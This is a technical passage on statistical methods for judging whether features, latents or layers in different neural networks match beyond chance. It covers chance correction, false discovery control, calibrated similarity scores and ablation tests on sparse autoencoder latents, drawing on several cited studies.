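Every row has 6,000 shared latents, but the reported fraction rises by more than half as the researcher tolerates more errors. A 5% target gives 27%, which is fairly close to the true 30%, but only because of the pass rates in this example. If the shared latents had weaker matches, the same target would give a much lower fraction.

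### Getting back to 30%

Rearranging the earlier formula for the declared share corrects for missed and false matches together:

π = (declared share − α) / (d − α)

where α is the chance that an unshared latent passes and d is the chance that a shared one does. At a cutoff of 0.5 this is (0.364 − 0.10)/(0.98 − 0.10) = 0.30. At 0.7 it is 0.252/0.84, and at 0.9 it is 0.120/0.40, both also 0.30. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

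The three cutoffs give the same estimate because the example supplies the exact values of α and d. In practice, the estimate depends on the accuracy of both values, and the cutoff determines which one matters more. At 0.5, assuming that α is 15% instead of 10% would lower the estimate to 26%. At 0.9, doubling α has no noticeable effect, but assuming that d is 30% instead of 40% raises the estimate to 40%. A researcher can check the assumed pass rates by repeating the calculation at several cutoffs. If the estimates differ, at least one of the rates is wrong.

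The null gives α. The value of d is harder to find because nobody has a list of the truly shared latents, but comparisons with several autoencoders can help. Suppose the researcher compares the first autoencoder with three others, the 6,000 shared latents have a counterpart in all three, and the comparisons are independent. At a cutoff of 0.7, 18.4% of latents match in all three and 9.8% match in exactly two. Nearly all of these are shared latents, for which the ratio of triple to double matches is d/(3(1 − d)). The observed ratio of 1.88 gives a d of 0.85, which is the true value in this example.

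Real comparisons are not independent in this way. In Paulo and Belrose's nine autoencoders, the same latents repeatedly went unmatched, so d probably varies between latents. Latents that have a counterpart but rarely pass would then look unshared, so the calculation would overestimate d and underestimate the universal fraction.

Storey's estimate does not use d. It uses the number of p-values above 0.5 instead. In the example it gives between 28.8% and 30%, because very few shared latents have p-values that high.

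Every version of the correction depends on what α covers. The 10% in the example includes both luck and broad shared patterns. A researcher who measured α by shuffling a large text would get almost zero at a cutoff of 0.5, because shuffled matches never score that high. The corrected fraction would then be 0.364/0.98, or 37.1%, slightly above the reported 36.4% instead of well below it.

### Correcting similarity between whole layers

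The clearest published comparison of results before and after a correction for chance covers whole layers, not individual features. It tests the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network processes images and the other text.

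Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment behind this claim. They ran 1,024 images through vision models from five families and the matching captions through language models from three, which gave 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. For each pair, they computed the similarity of every layer of one model to every layer of the other and kept the highest value, as Huh and colleagues had done. They then repeated the search after applying the joint shuffle described earlier to the inputs.

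They used the shuffled values to rescale the real score:

calibrated score = (observed − critical value) / (maximum − critical value)

The critical value is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores pooled with the observed score, and any observed score below it becomes zero. A perfect match keeps its score of 1. Because each of the 204 pairs is a separate test, Gröger and colleagues also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across the pairs.

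Correcting for chance matters most for similarity measures that grow as layers get wider. One of these, linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one layer with those in the other. If two unrelated layers each have d independent, equally variable dimensions and the study uses n inputs, their linear CKA is roughly r/(1 + r), where r = d/n. The experiment covered r from 0.19 to 8, for which this formula gives chance similarities from 0.16 to 0.89.

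Suppose a narrow pair of models scores 0.30 and a wide pair scores 0.91, with critical values of 0.16 and 0.89 respectively. The calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.18, so nearly all of the difference between the raw scores came from layer width.

The chance level of measures based on neighbours does not depend on width. Mutual k-nearest neighbours, for example, finds the ten inputs closest to each input in each model and reports the share that the two lists have in common. For unrelated models this share averages 10/1,023, or about 1%.

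Gröger and colleagues measured how closely each score followed the language models' capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Whole arrangement, after rotating one to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours | Which inputs are neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
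| CKNNA | Similarities among near neighbours only | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The trend towards greater similarity in more capable models largely disappeared for the global measures but survived for the local ones. Even at the local level, the models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared language models with models that process video. They conclude that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, which is a weaker claim than the original hypothesis.

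In September 2026, You and colleagues disputed the reading of this result as a contrast between local and global similarity. The measures differ in more than scale, because the local measure that survived best compares only which inputs are neighbours, while the global measures compare numerical distances or similarities. To separate these differences, You and colleagues built a global measure that does not compare numerical distances or similarities. For each model, they connect all the inputs into a single network with the shortest possible total length of links, called a minimum spanning tree. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated trees share about 0.2% of their links on average.

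After the same calibration, this global score still generally rose with capability. You and colleagues then made both measures stricter by reducing the weight of each shared link when the two models disagree about its length. A link with normalised lengths of 0.50 and 0.55 keeps 91% of its weight in their tolerant setting and less than 0.01% in their moderate one. As the requirement tightened, similarity fell and the trend flattened at both scales. Since the calibration was the same throughout, whether there was convergence depended on what was compared.

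Features raise the same two problems, but to different degrees. The calibration lowered linear CKA scores so much because the study had only 1,024 inputs for layers with up to several thousand dimensions. For a single neuron on 100 million tokens, the higher estimate of the best chance match was only 0.014, and rescaling a correlation of 0.50 to account for it gives 0.493. Applying this procedure to individual neurons at a fixed cutoff would therefore barely change the universal fraction.

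### A chance floor that differs between units

Subtracting chance matters more when some units would score much higher than others by chance. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, dealt with this problem in 162 vision models, including convolutional networks, transformers and a few other designs. They showed every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and computed the similarity between each model's final internal representations of every pair of photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, for a total of 8,100.

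A dimension here is a list of 22,248 nonnegative numbers, one for each photograph. For example, a dimension for food would have high numbers for photographs of food and numbers near zero for the rest. Dimensions from different models can be compared directly because all the models saw the same photographs. For each pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions one to one using squared cosine similarity. A dimension's universality score is its average similarity to its partners in the other 161 models.

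Dimensions with no negative values have a positive cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. Suppose one dimension is 1 for a share f of the photographs and 0 for the rest, and an unrelated dimension is 1 for a share g. Their squared cosine similarity is about f × g. Two unrelated dimensions that each cover half of the photographs score about 0.25, while two that each cover 5% score about 0.0025. Ranking by raw score would place the broad pair above two narrow dimensions with a real but partial match that score 0.20.

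To correct for chance, Mahner and colleagues shuffled the photographs in one model's dimensions and calibrated the scores against the shuffled result. Shuffling keeps each dimension's spread of values, so a broad dimension gets a higher chance baseline than a narrow one. After calibration, scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with a median of 0.22. When they reran the decomposition on the same model, dimensions matched with a median score of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached only 64% of the median score from a rerun.

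The main text reports only calibrated scores, so it doesn't show how much calibration lowered them or how many dimensions changed rank. In the example above, subtracting the floor removes nearly all of the broad pair's score but almost none of the narrow pair's. If broad dimensions are common, calibration must have changed the ranking as well as the scores.

Other checks show that the calibrated ranking is fairly stable. When Mahner and colleagues used a different set of photographs, with objects in cluttered rooms and at odd angles, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.81 with the original. Recomputing the scores with only 32 models gave a correlation of 0.97, and leaving out whole families of models gave 0.83. These checks all change the data but keep the same null, so they don't test how a different null would affect the ranking.

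A stricter null, which shuffles photographs only within each kind of object, would probably lower the scores of the most universal dimensions in particular. In the top tenth, about 78% of the variation lies between kinds of object and only 22% between photographs of the same kind. The stricter shuffle would keep most of that similarity, so two dimensions would have to agree on finer details to score well. Mahner and colleagues didn't run this test, and a high score against their null may only mean that both dimensions distinguish animals from tools.

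They never convert the scores into a universal fraction, so they don't have to choose a cutoff. But a score near 0.5 could mean that a feature has a partner with a cosine similarity of about 0.71 in every model, or that it has a perfect partner in half of the models and none in the rest.

Mahner and colleagues give no list of dimensions declared universal, so there is no set of 8,100 tests to correct for. They do correct for multiple tests when they compare groups of models, and in one case this changes whether a difference is significant. Among ten networks with the same design that learned from unlabelled images, those trained with a contrastive method, which teaches a network to tell images apart, had more universal dimensions. After a Bonferroni correction, the p-value for this difference was 0.065, just short of significance. The published test statistics fit a correction for five comparisons,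 which implies a p-value of about 0.013 before correction. The correction does not change the size of the difference.

### Testing sets of latents

For latents from different language models, a comparison with chance usually covers a whole set of matches. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether the latents of two models are arranged in similar ways. For each latent in one model, they found the latent in the other with the most strongly correlated activations. They then compared the decoder vectors of the matched latents using SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis), which looks for matching directions in two sets of vectors and averages their correlations. SVCCA works even when the two models represent the same thing along different axes.

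Before the comparison, they kept only one-to-one pairs with a correlation of at least 0.1 and at least one keyword in common among the five tokens that activate each latent most. They also dropped latents that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding. These filters typically left about 20% of pairs. This share is not a universal fraction, because the correlation cutoff is far below the 0.5 or 0.7 used in other studies.

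Their main null keeps the selected latents but shuffles their pairing. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the real pairs had an SVCCA score of 0.70, while random pairings averaged 0.009. They also tested groups of latents about particular subjects. The next table gives their results for one layer of Gemma 1 2B and one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The rescaled score, added here, is (real − random) / (1 − random).

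| Subject | Pairs | Score | Score for random pairs | Rescaled score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and roles | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Emotions | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Calendar | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Time | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The score of random pairs depends on group size, ranging from 0.06 for 228 pairs to 0.17 for 21. Subtracting this chance score lowers all six subjects' scores but keeps the subjects in the same order. Ranking by p-value gives a different order. Countries fails the 5% test with a score of 0.39, while nature passes with 0.30, because scores vary more by chance in small groups.

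Lan and colleagues compare each p-value with 0.05 and describe no adjustment for the number of subjects or layers tested. Adjusting would not change the results in this table, since five subjects would still be significant and countries would not under either Holm's procedure or Benjamini-Hochberg.

Comparing the 6 layers of Pythia-70m with the 12 layers of Pythia-160m involves more tests, one for each of the 72 pairs. With 100 random pairings for each pair of layers, the smallest valid p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, although the paper reports values of 0.00. A Bonferroni or Holm correction would require a p-value of 0.0007 or less for the first pair of layers, which 100 random pairings can't produce, so no pair would remain significant. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, pairs with the smallest p-value remain significant if there are at least 15 of them. Almost all of the 55 pairs that don't involve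 either model's first layer had p-values between 0.00 and 0.01, so most of them would probably remain significant.

None of these p-values is for an individual latent, so there was no correction for the thousands of latents compared. The small amount of text suggests that a correction would matter. Lan and colleagues matched the Pythia latents on 30,000 tokens, with 32,768 latents in each autoencoder. If every candidate fired on one random token, about two thirds of the latents that fire on a single token would have a perfect match by chance. These pairs would also pass the keyword filter because they would share their top token, though latents this rare may be a small part of the total.

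For a second baseline, more directly relevant to the fraction, Lan and colleagues trained autoencoders on a Pythia-70m whose weights were random except in the embedding layer, and compared them with autoencoders trained on the real model. About 1% of pairs survived the filters, with very low similarity scores. Other comparisons that used autoencoders with the same short training kept about 2% to 4%. If the random model shows how many pairs survive without any learned similarity, such pairs could make up a quarter to a half of the survivors in those comparisons. When the autoencoders were trained on about 80 times as much text, 20% to 30% of pairs survived, so the quality of the autoencoders changed the fraction far more than subtracting this baseline would.

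### Which way the fraction moves

At a fixed cutoff, correcting for false matches alone can only lower the universal fraction, by an amount that depends on the null. The fraction hardly falls against shuffled text for neurons studied on millions of tokens, but it can fall a lot against a null that keeps broad patterns, as in the invented example, where removing the false matches at a cutoff of 0.5 lowers it from 36.4% to 29.4%. Correcting for missed matches raises the fraction, and at strict cutoffs this increase is larger than the decrease from removing false matches.

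Setting the cutoff with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can raise the universal fraction well above the published one, and probably would for GPT2-medium with a shuffle null. A minimum-effect null at 0.5 would leave the fraction about the same as published or slightly lower. Both are expectations, not published results.

If all units share one null, a higher similarity always means a smaller or equal p-value, so the correction moves the cutoff without reordering the units, whatever the choice of q. The ranking can change only if the chance level differs from unit to unit, as it does for rare latents, for Mahner and colleagues' broad dimensions and for Gurnee and colleagues' excess correlation.

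There is little evidence on how much correction changes rankings. The order of Lan and colleagues' six subjects stayed the same after correction, but these are groups of latents, and their chance levels differed by only 0.11. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison of layers, chance similarity under linear CKA can differ by 0.7 between narrow and wide models, and the relation between similarity and capability weakened sharply after correction. Individual units are probably closer to Lan and colleagues' subjects when a study uses a lot of text and excludes rare units. A study could check this by reporting the rank correlation between its units' raw and corrected scores, which needs no computation beyond the correction itself.

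## Does a feature that passes the cutoff do the same thing in both networks?

False discovery control limits how many declared matches are false under the chosen similarity measure, but it can't show that the measure captures what a researcher means by "the same feature". Suppose a study declares 1,000 latents matched because their activations correlate above 0.5, at a false discovery rate of 5%. On average, about 950 or more of those correlations are above 0.5. That guarantee would still hold if, in 400 of the pairs, removing one latent affected the model's output differently from removing the other. More text and more shuffles make the correlations more precise, but they don't show whether the matched latents have the same effect.

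### When similarity measures disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder similarity and activation similarity can differ completely. Suppose a feature has strengths 1, 3, 2 and 5 on four tokens. Two autoencoders each represent it with a weak-signal latent, which fires when the strength is 2 or less, and a strong-signal latent, which fires when it is greater. All four latents have the same decoder vector. The first autoencoder's weak-signal latent has activations 1, 0, 2, 0, and the second autoencoder's strong-signal latent has 0, 3, 0, 5. These two latents have a decoder similarity of 1 but never fire on the same token.

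Two latents can also have identical activations even if their decoder vectors are at right angles. This happens when the features they represent always occur together at equal strength. A permutation test on activations would give this pair the smallest possible p-value. This is an extreme case, because an autoencoder trained to use few latents would probably merge two such features. But milder disagreement is common, as the gap between 1% and about 30% of latents matched in TinyStories-1M showed.

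A third measure, causal similarity, compares the changes in the model's output when each latent is removed. If the rest of the network were linear, causal similarity would equal the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two decoder vectors after the later layers have transformed them. Activation similarity would then be an upper limit on causal similarity, but decoder similarity would not be a reliable guide to it. For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if only the second coordinate affects the output, the two latents have exactly opposite effects.

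### How a split feature fails the cutoff

One autoencoder may have a single latent for a feature while another splits the same occurrences among several latents with the same decoder vector. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the activation similarity between the single latent and one of those latents is then the square root of that latent's share of the activation energy (the sum of squared activations).

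| How the feature is split | Activation similarity of each part | Parts that pass 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal parts | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.89, 0.45 | 1 |
| Three equal parts | 0.58 each | 0 |
| Four equal parts | 0.50 each | 0 |

In the last two rows, the single latent counts as unmatched, although the parts together reproduce it exactly. Every part would pass a cutoff on decoder similarity.

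Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to handle such cases. Their method distributes each latent's share of the total activation energy among the latents of the other autoencoder, minimizing the total dissimilarity between paired latents, weighted by the energy assigned to each pair. If a feature is split into four equal parts, a quarter of its energy goes to each.

How well two features match can depend on which network you start from. In two autoencoders trained on TinyStories-1M, a latent that responds to "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 98.75% of its energy to one latent in the other autoencoder. That energy made up only 54.76% of the second latent's total, so nearly half of the second latent must be matched elsewhere.

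They also derive confidence intervals for these fractions, treating documents as the independent observations and estimating how much each one shifts the result through both the similarities and the energy shares. In a simulation with known answers, 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5% to 95.5% of the time. A related method resamples documents to get an interval for an ordinary universal fraction. The share of latents with activation similarity of at least 0.7 was 2.2 percentage points lower on stories about family than on stories about animals, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.7 points. The universal fraction depends on the evaluation text even for the same autoencoders.

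The intervals can fail when a fraction depends heavily on a few rare documents. If the activations that determine the fraction appear in only one document in 1,000, a sample of 768 documents will include none of those documents 46% of the time. In the worst case that Suvorikova and colleagues construct, the interval then has zero width and misses the true value, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value at most 54% of the time.

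Like other document-based intervals, these leave out variation between training runs, which was larger here. For the difference in total transport cost between the two topics, the standard error was 0.0038 across five seeds, compared with 0.0018 from the choice of documents. Transport avoids a similarity cutoff, but the researcher still has to choose how widely the method spreads each latent's energy, and the fractions depend on that setting. Over the range tested, the effective number of partners per latent rose from 2.7 to 39.3, out of 64.

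### Partners that agree but are not close

Paulo and Belrose used agreement between encoder and decoder matchings as a sign of a real match when they chose the 0.7 cutoff. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that this agreement can be weak evidence. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched each one to a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

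| Type of autoencoder | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

In the first row, the average decoder similarity of matched latents was only 0.454. Agreement means that both matchings chose the same best available partner, which can still be a poor match. In one matched pair with similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, and the second to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair above 0.8, both responded to comparative adjectives. These are single examples that Ghosh and colleagues selected, so they don't show how often meanings differ at each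 level of similarity.

The high agreement may also arise simply because the two runs started from the same random weights. They probably did, since the matched latents have the same index number in both autoencoders in two of the three example pairs, which would almost never happen by chance with more than 16,000 latents. Some latents may then be matched to the same partner twice because both latents in the pair still resemble their common starting point, especially after little training.

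The autoencoders trained on less text reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference and often scored about as well on tests such as finding a concept in a single latent. Two autoencoders can therefore perform similarly overall even if few of their latents match closely.

### Removing a latent and its match

Karl Li tested directly whether matched latents do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses two vision encoders, Meta's DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP, which turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers. In each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders from different seeds on one layer, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired every sampled latent with its one-to-one match in each of the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The test has four steps:

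1. Remove the first latent by subtracting its contribution (its activation times its decoder vector) from every patch, then run the later layers.
2. Record how the encoder's output changes.
3. Start again from the unedited encoder and do the same with the matched latent.
4. Add up the squared difference between the two changes over 500 held-out images, and divide by the squared size of the first change.

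The result is the output error, and a pair passes if it is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. If the changes are equally large, their cosine similarity must be at least 0.875. The measure is not symmetric. If the second latent has the same effect as the first at twice the size, the error is 1 and the pair fails, but if the roles are reversed, the error is 0.25 and the pair passes.

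| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per autoencoder | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7 | 512 (20%) | 1,338 (52%) | 2,016 (79%) |
| Pairs that pass the removal test | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Share of the pairs above 0.7 that fail | 41% | 21% | 11% |

In these settings, every pair that passed was above 0.7 on both similarities, so the usual cutoff excluded none of them. But it also accepted many pairs with different effects, including 208 of the 512 in layer 6 of DINOv2. Changing the bound from 0.25 to 0.1 or 0.5 would change the pass rate in that layer to 7.5% or 16.3%, respectively, though the order of the three settings would stay the same.

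In Li's controls, none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second autoencoder had random decoder vectors that stayed fixed in training. When the second autoencoder was trained on artificial data with a bell-shaped distribution, one of 5,120 pairs across two settings passed. None of the 4,608 pairs from the shuffled matches described earlier passed. A random partner had little chance of passing, so these controls give little evidence about how often a similar but different latent would pass.

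For a harder check, Li copied each autoencoder, keeping every decoder vector but swapping the encoder vectors among the latents. Each latent and its copy then had a decoder similarity of 1 but usually fired on different patches. None of the 640 pairs per setting passed.

Splitting explains few of the failures. Li tried to replace the first latent with up to eight latents from the other autoencoder, and then with a weighted sum of all of them. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs at or below 0.7 on either similarity, and at most 11 of them passed with the weighted sum. If clean splits were common, many more should have passed.

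### Fitting a cutoff to an outcome

Li also used the removal test to choose cutoffs, and reserved a fourth setting for this, layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents. Li tried cutoffs in steps of 0.01 on both similarities and kept the combination that best predicted which of the 2,560 pairs in this setting passed the removal test. That combination, a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 and an encoder similarity of at least 0.71, predicted 2,505 pairs correctly. Li fixed both cutoffs before measuring the other three settings.

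| Setting | Pairs declared matched | Declared but fail the test | Pass the test but not declared | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 255 | 4 | 53 | 57 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 993 | 1 | 65 | 66 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, fewer latents | 1,734 | 15 | 71 | 86 |

Errors make up 2.2% to 3.4% of all pairs. A cutoff of 0.7 on both similarities would have produced 208, 281 and 226 errors, all of them false matches. With the fitted cutoffs, at most 1.6% of the declared matches fail the removal test, so the list is trustworthy under that definition of a match.

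The cutoffs transferred less well to an earlier layer of the same model than to a different model at the same depth. They missed 17% of the passing pairs in layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 6% in SigLIP and 4% in the autoencoders with fewer latents. The autoencoders in layer 6 had far more latents active per patch (552, against 76 in the setting with the fewest), which may partly explain the difference.

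Li's second rule compares what the two latents add at the layer where they are removed. It doesn't need the later layers. If c is the decoder similarity, ρ the activation similarity and r the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's, the error at that layer is

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

and the rule predicts a pass if this is at most 0.25. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². The product cρ must therefore be at least √0.75, or about 0.87. Two latents with a decoder similarity of 0.7 can't meet this bound even if they fire on exactly the same patches. At a decoder similarity of 0.96, the activation similarity must be at least 0.90. The formula also covers split features. A part with a share s of the energy has an error of 1 − s, so it passes only if it carries at least three quarters of the original latent.

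The layer rule made 34, 23 and 34 errors in the three settings, fewer than the fitted cosine cutoffs in each. It also made fewer errors than the cutoffs on 500 fresh images and on a second sample of latents. One of its errors persisted on a third set of images, where the pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451. Later layers can enlarge a small difference, so a comparison at one layer can't fully replace the removal test.

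Li reports fixing the 0.25 bound, the first two controls, the cosine cutoffs and three comparisons before measuring the three settings. Li later added the shuffled matches, the layer rule, the other two bounds, the fresh images and the second sample of latents. The later checks support the layer rule's advantage, but Li devised the rule after seeing the removal results for the same autoencoders, so a new set of models would be a stronger test.

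The first of the three planned comparisons succeeded, because matched pairs passed much more often than the controls. The second was whether the removal test's results on two halves of the images agreed with each other clearly more often than the cosine cutoffs agreed with the test. The difference reached the required margin in only one setting, where it did so by a single pair, and in none on the fresh images. The fitted cutoffs therefore predicted the test's results nearly as well as repeating the test on other images did. Li couldn't carry out the third comparison, which was about meaning.

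A study of other models could follow the same procedure:

1. Choose an outcome that matters for the intended use, and a bound on how much two latents may differ.
2. Measure the outcome for a sample of pairs in a development set of models.
3. Fit the similarity cutoff that best predicts the outcome, then freeze it.
4. Apply it to models or layers that played no part in the fit, and report false and missed matches separately.

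The fit should reflect the purpose of the study. Li weighted both kinds of error equally. A researcher who wants a reliable list of universal features could penalise false matches more heavily, while one who wants to estimate the universal fraction could choose the cutoff at which the two kinds of error cancel out. In layer 6, the frozen cutoffs give a universal fraction of 10%, close to the 12% from the removal test and half the 20% from a cutoff of 0.7.

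### What calibration costs and what it leaves open

On one graphics processor, the removal test took 1.08 seconds per pair for layer 6 of DINOv2, and the layer rule took 0.01 seconds. Testing all 6,144 latents against one other autoencoder would take nearly two hours with the removal test and about a minute with the layer rule. For SigLIP, where only one layer follows the removal, the test took 0.14 seconds per pair. The running time grows with the number of latents, the number of later layers and the amount of data, so it would be much longer for large language models.

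Most of the removal tests can be skipped once the cutoffs exist. Li suggests accepting the prediction when the cosine cutoffs and the layer rule agree, and running the removal test only when they disagree. That left 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs to test in each setting, though 13 to 27 of the accepted predictions were still wrong.

Calibration replaces an arbitrary similarity cutoff with an arbitrary bound on an outcome. A bound of 0.25 on the output error has a clearer meaning than a cosine of 0.7, but nothing in the data requires it, and calibrating against another outcome could give a different cutoff. For example, two latents might have the same effect when removed but different effects when amplified.

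The removal test also doesn't show that two latents have the same meaning. Li tried to name latents by the type of object they respond to in labelled photographs, to check whether both latents in a passing pair got the same name. More than nine in ten latents got no name, because the labels cover whole objects and most latents respond to something else.

The fitted values of 0.96 and 0.71 come from one kind of autoencoder, trained with one recipe on vision encoders. They haven't been tested on language models or TopK autoencoders, so replacing 0.7 with 0.96 everywhere would repeat the mistake of borrowing a cutoff from a different setting.

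All of Li's pairs also come from autoencoders trained on the same encoder, so both removals change the same output. Two separately trained vision encoders have outputs in different spaces, so subtracting one change from the other would be meaningless without first aligning them. Language models with the same vocabulary could be compared by how each removal changes the next-token probabilities, but the bound and the cutoffs would have to be refitted.
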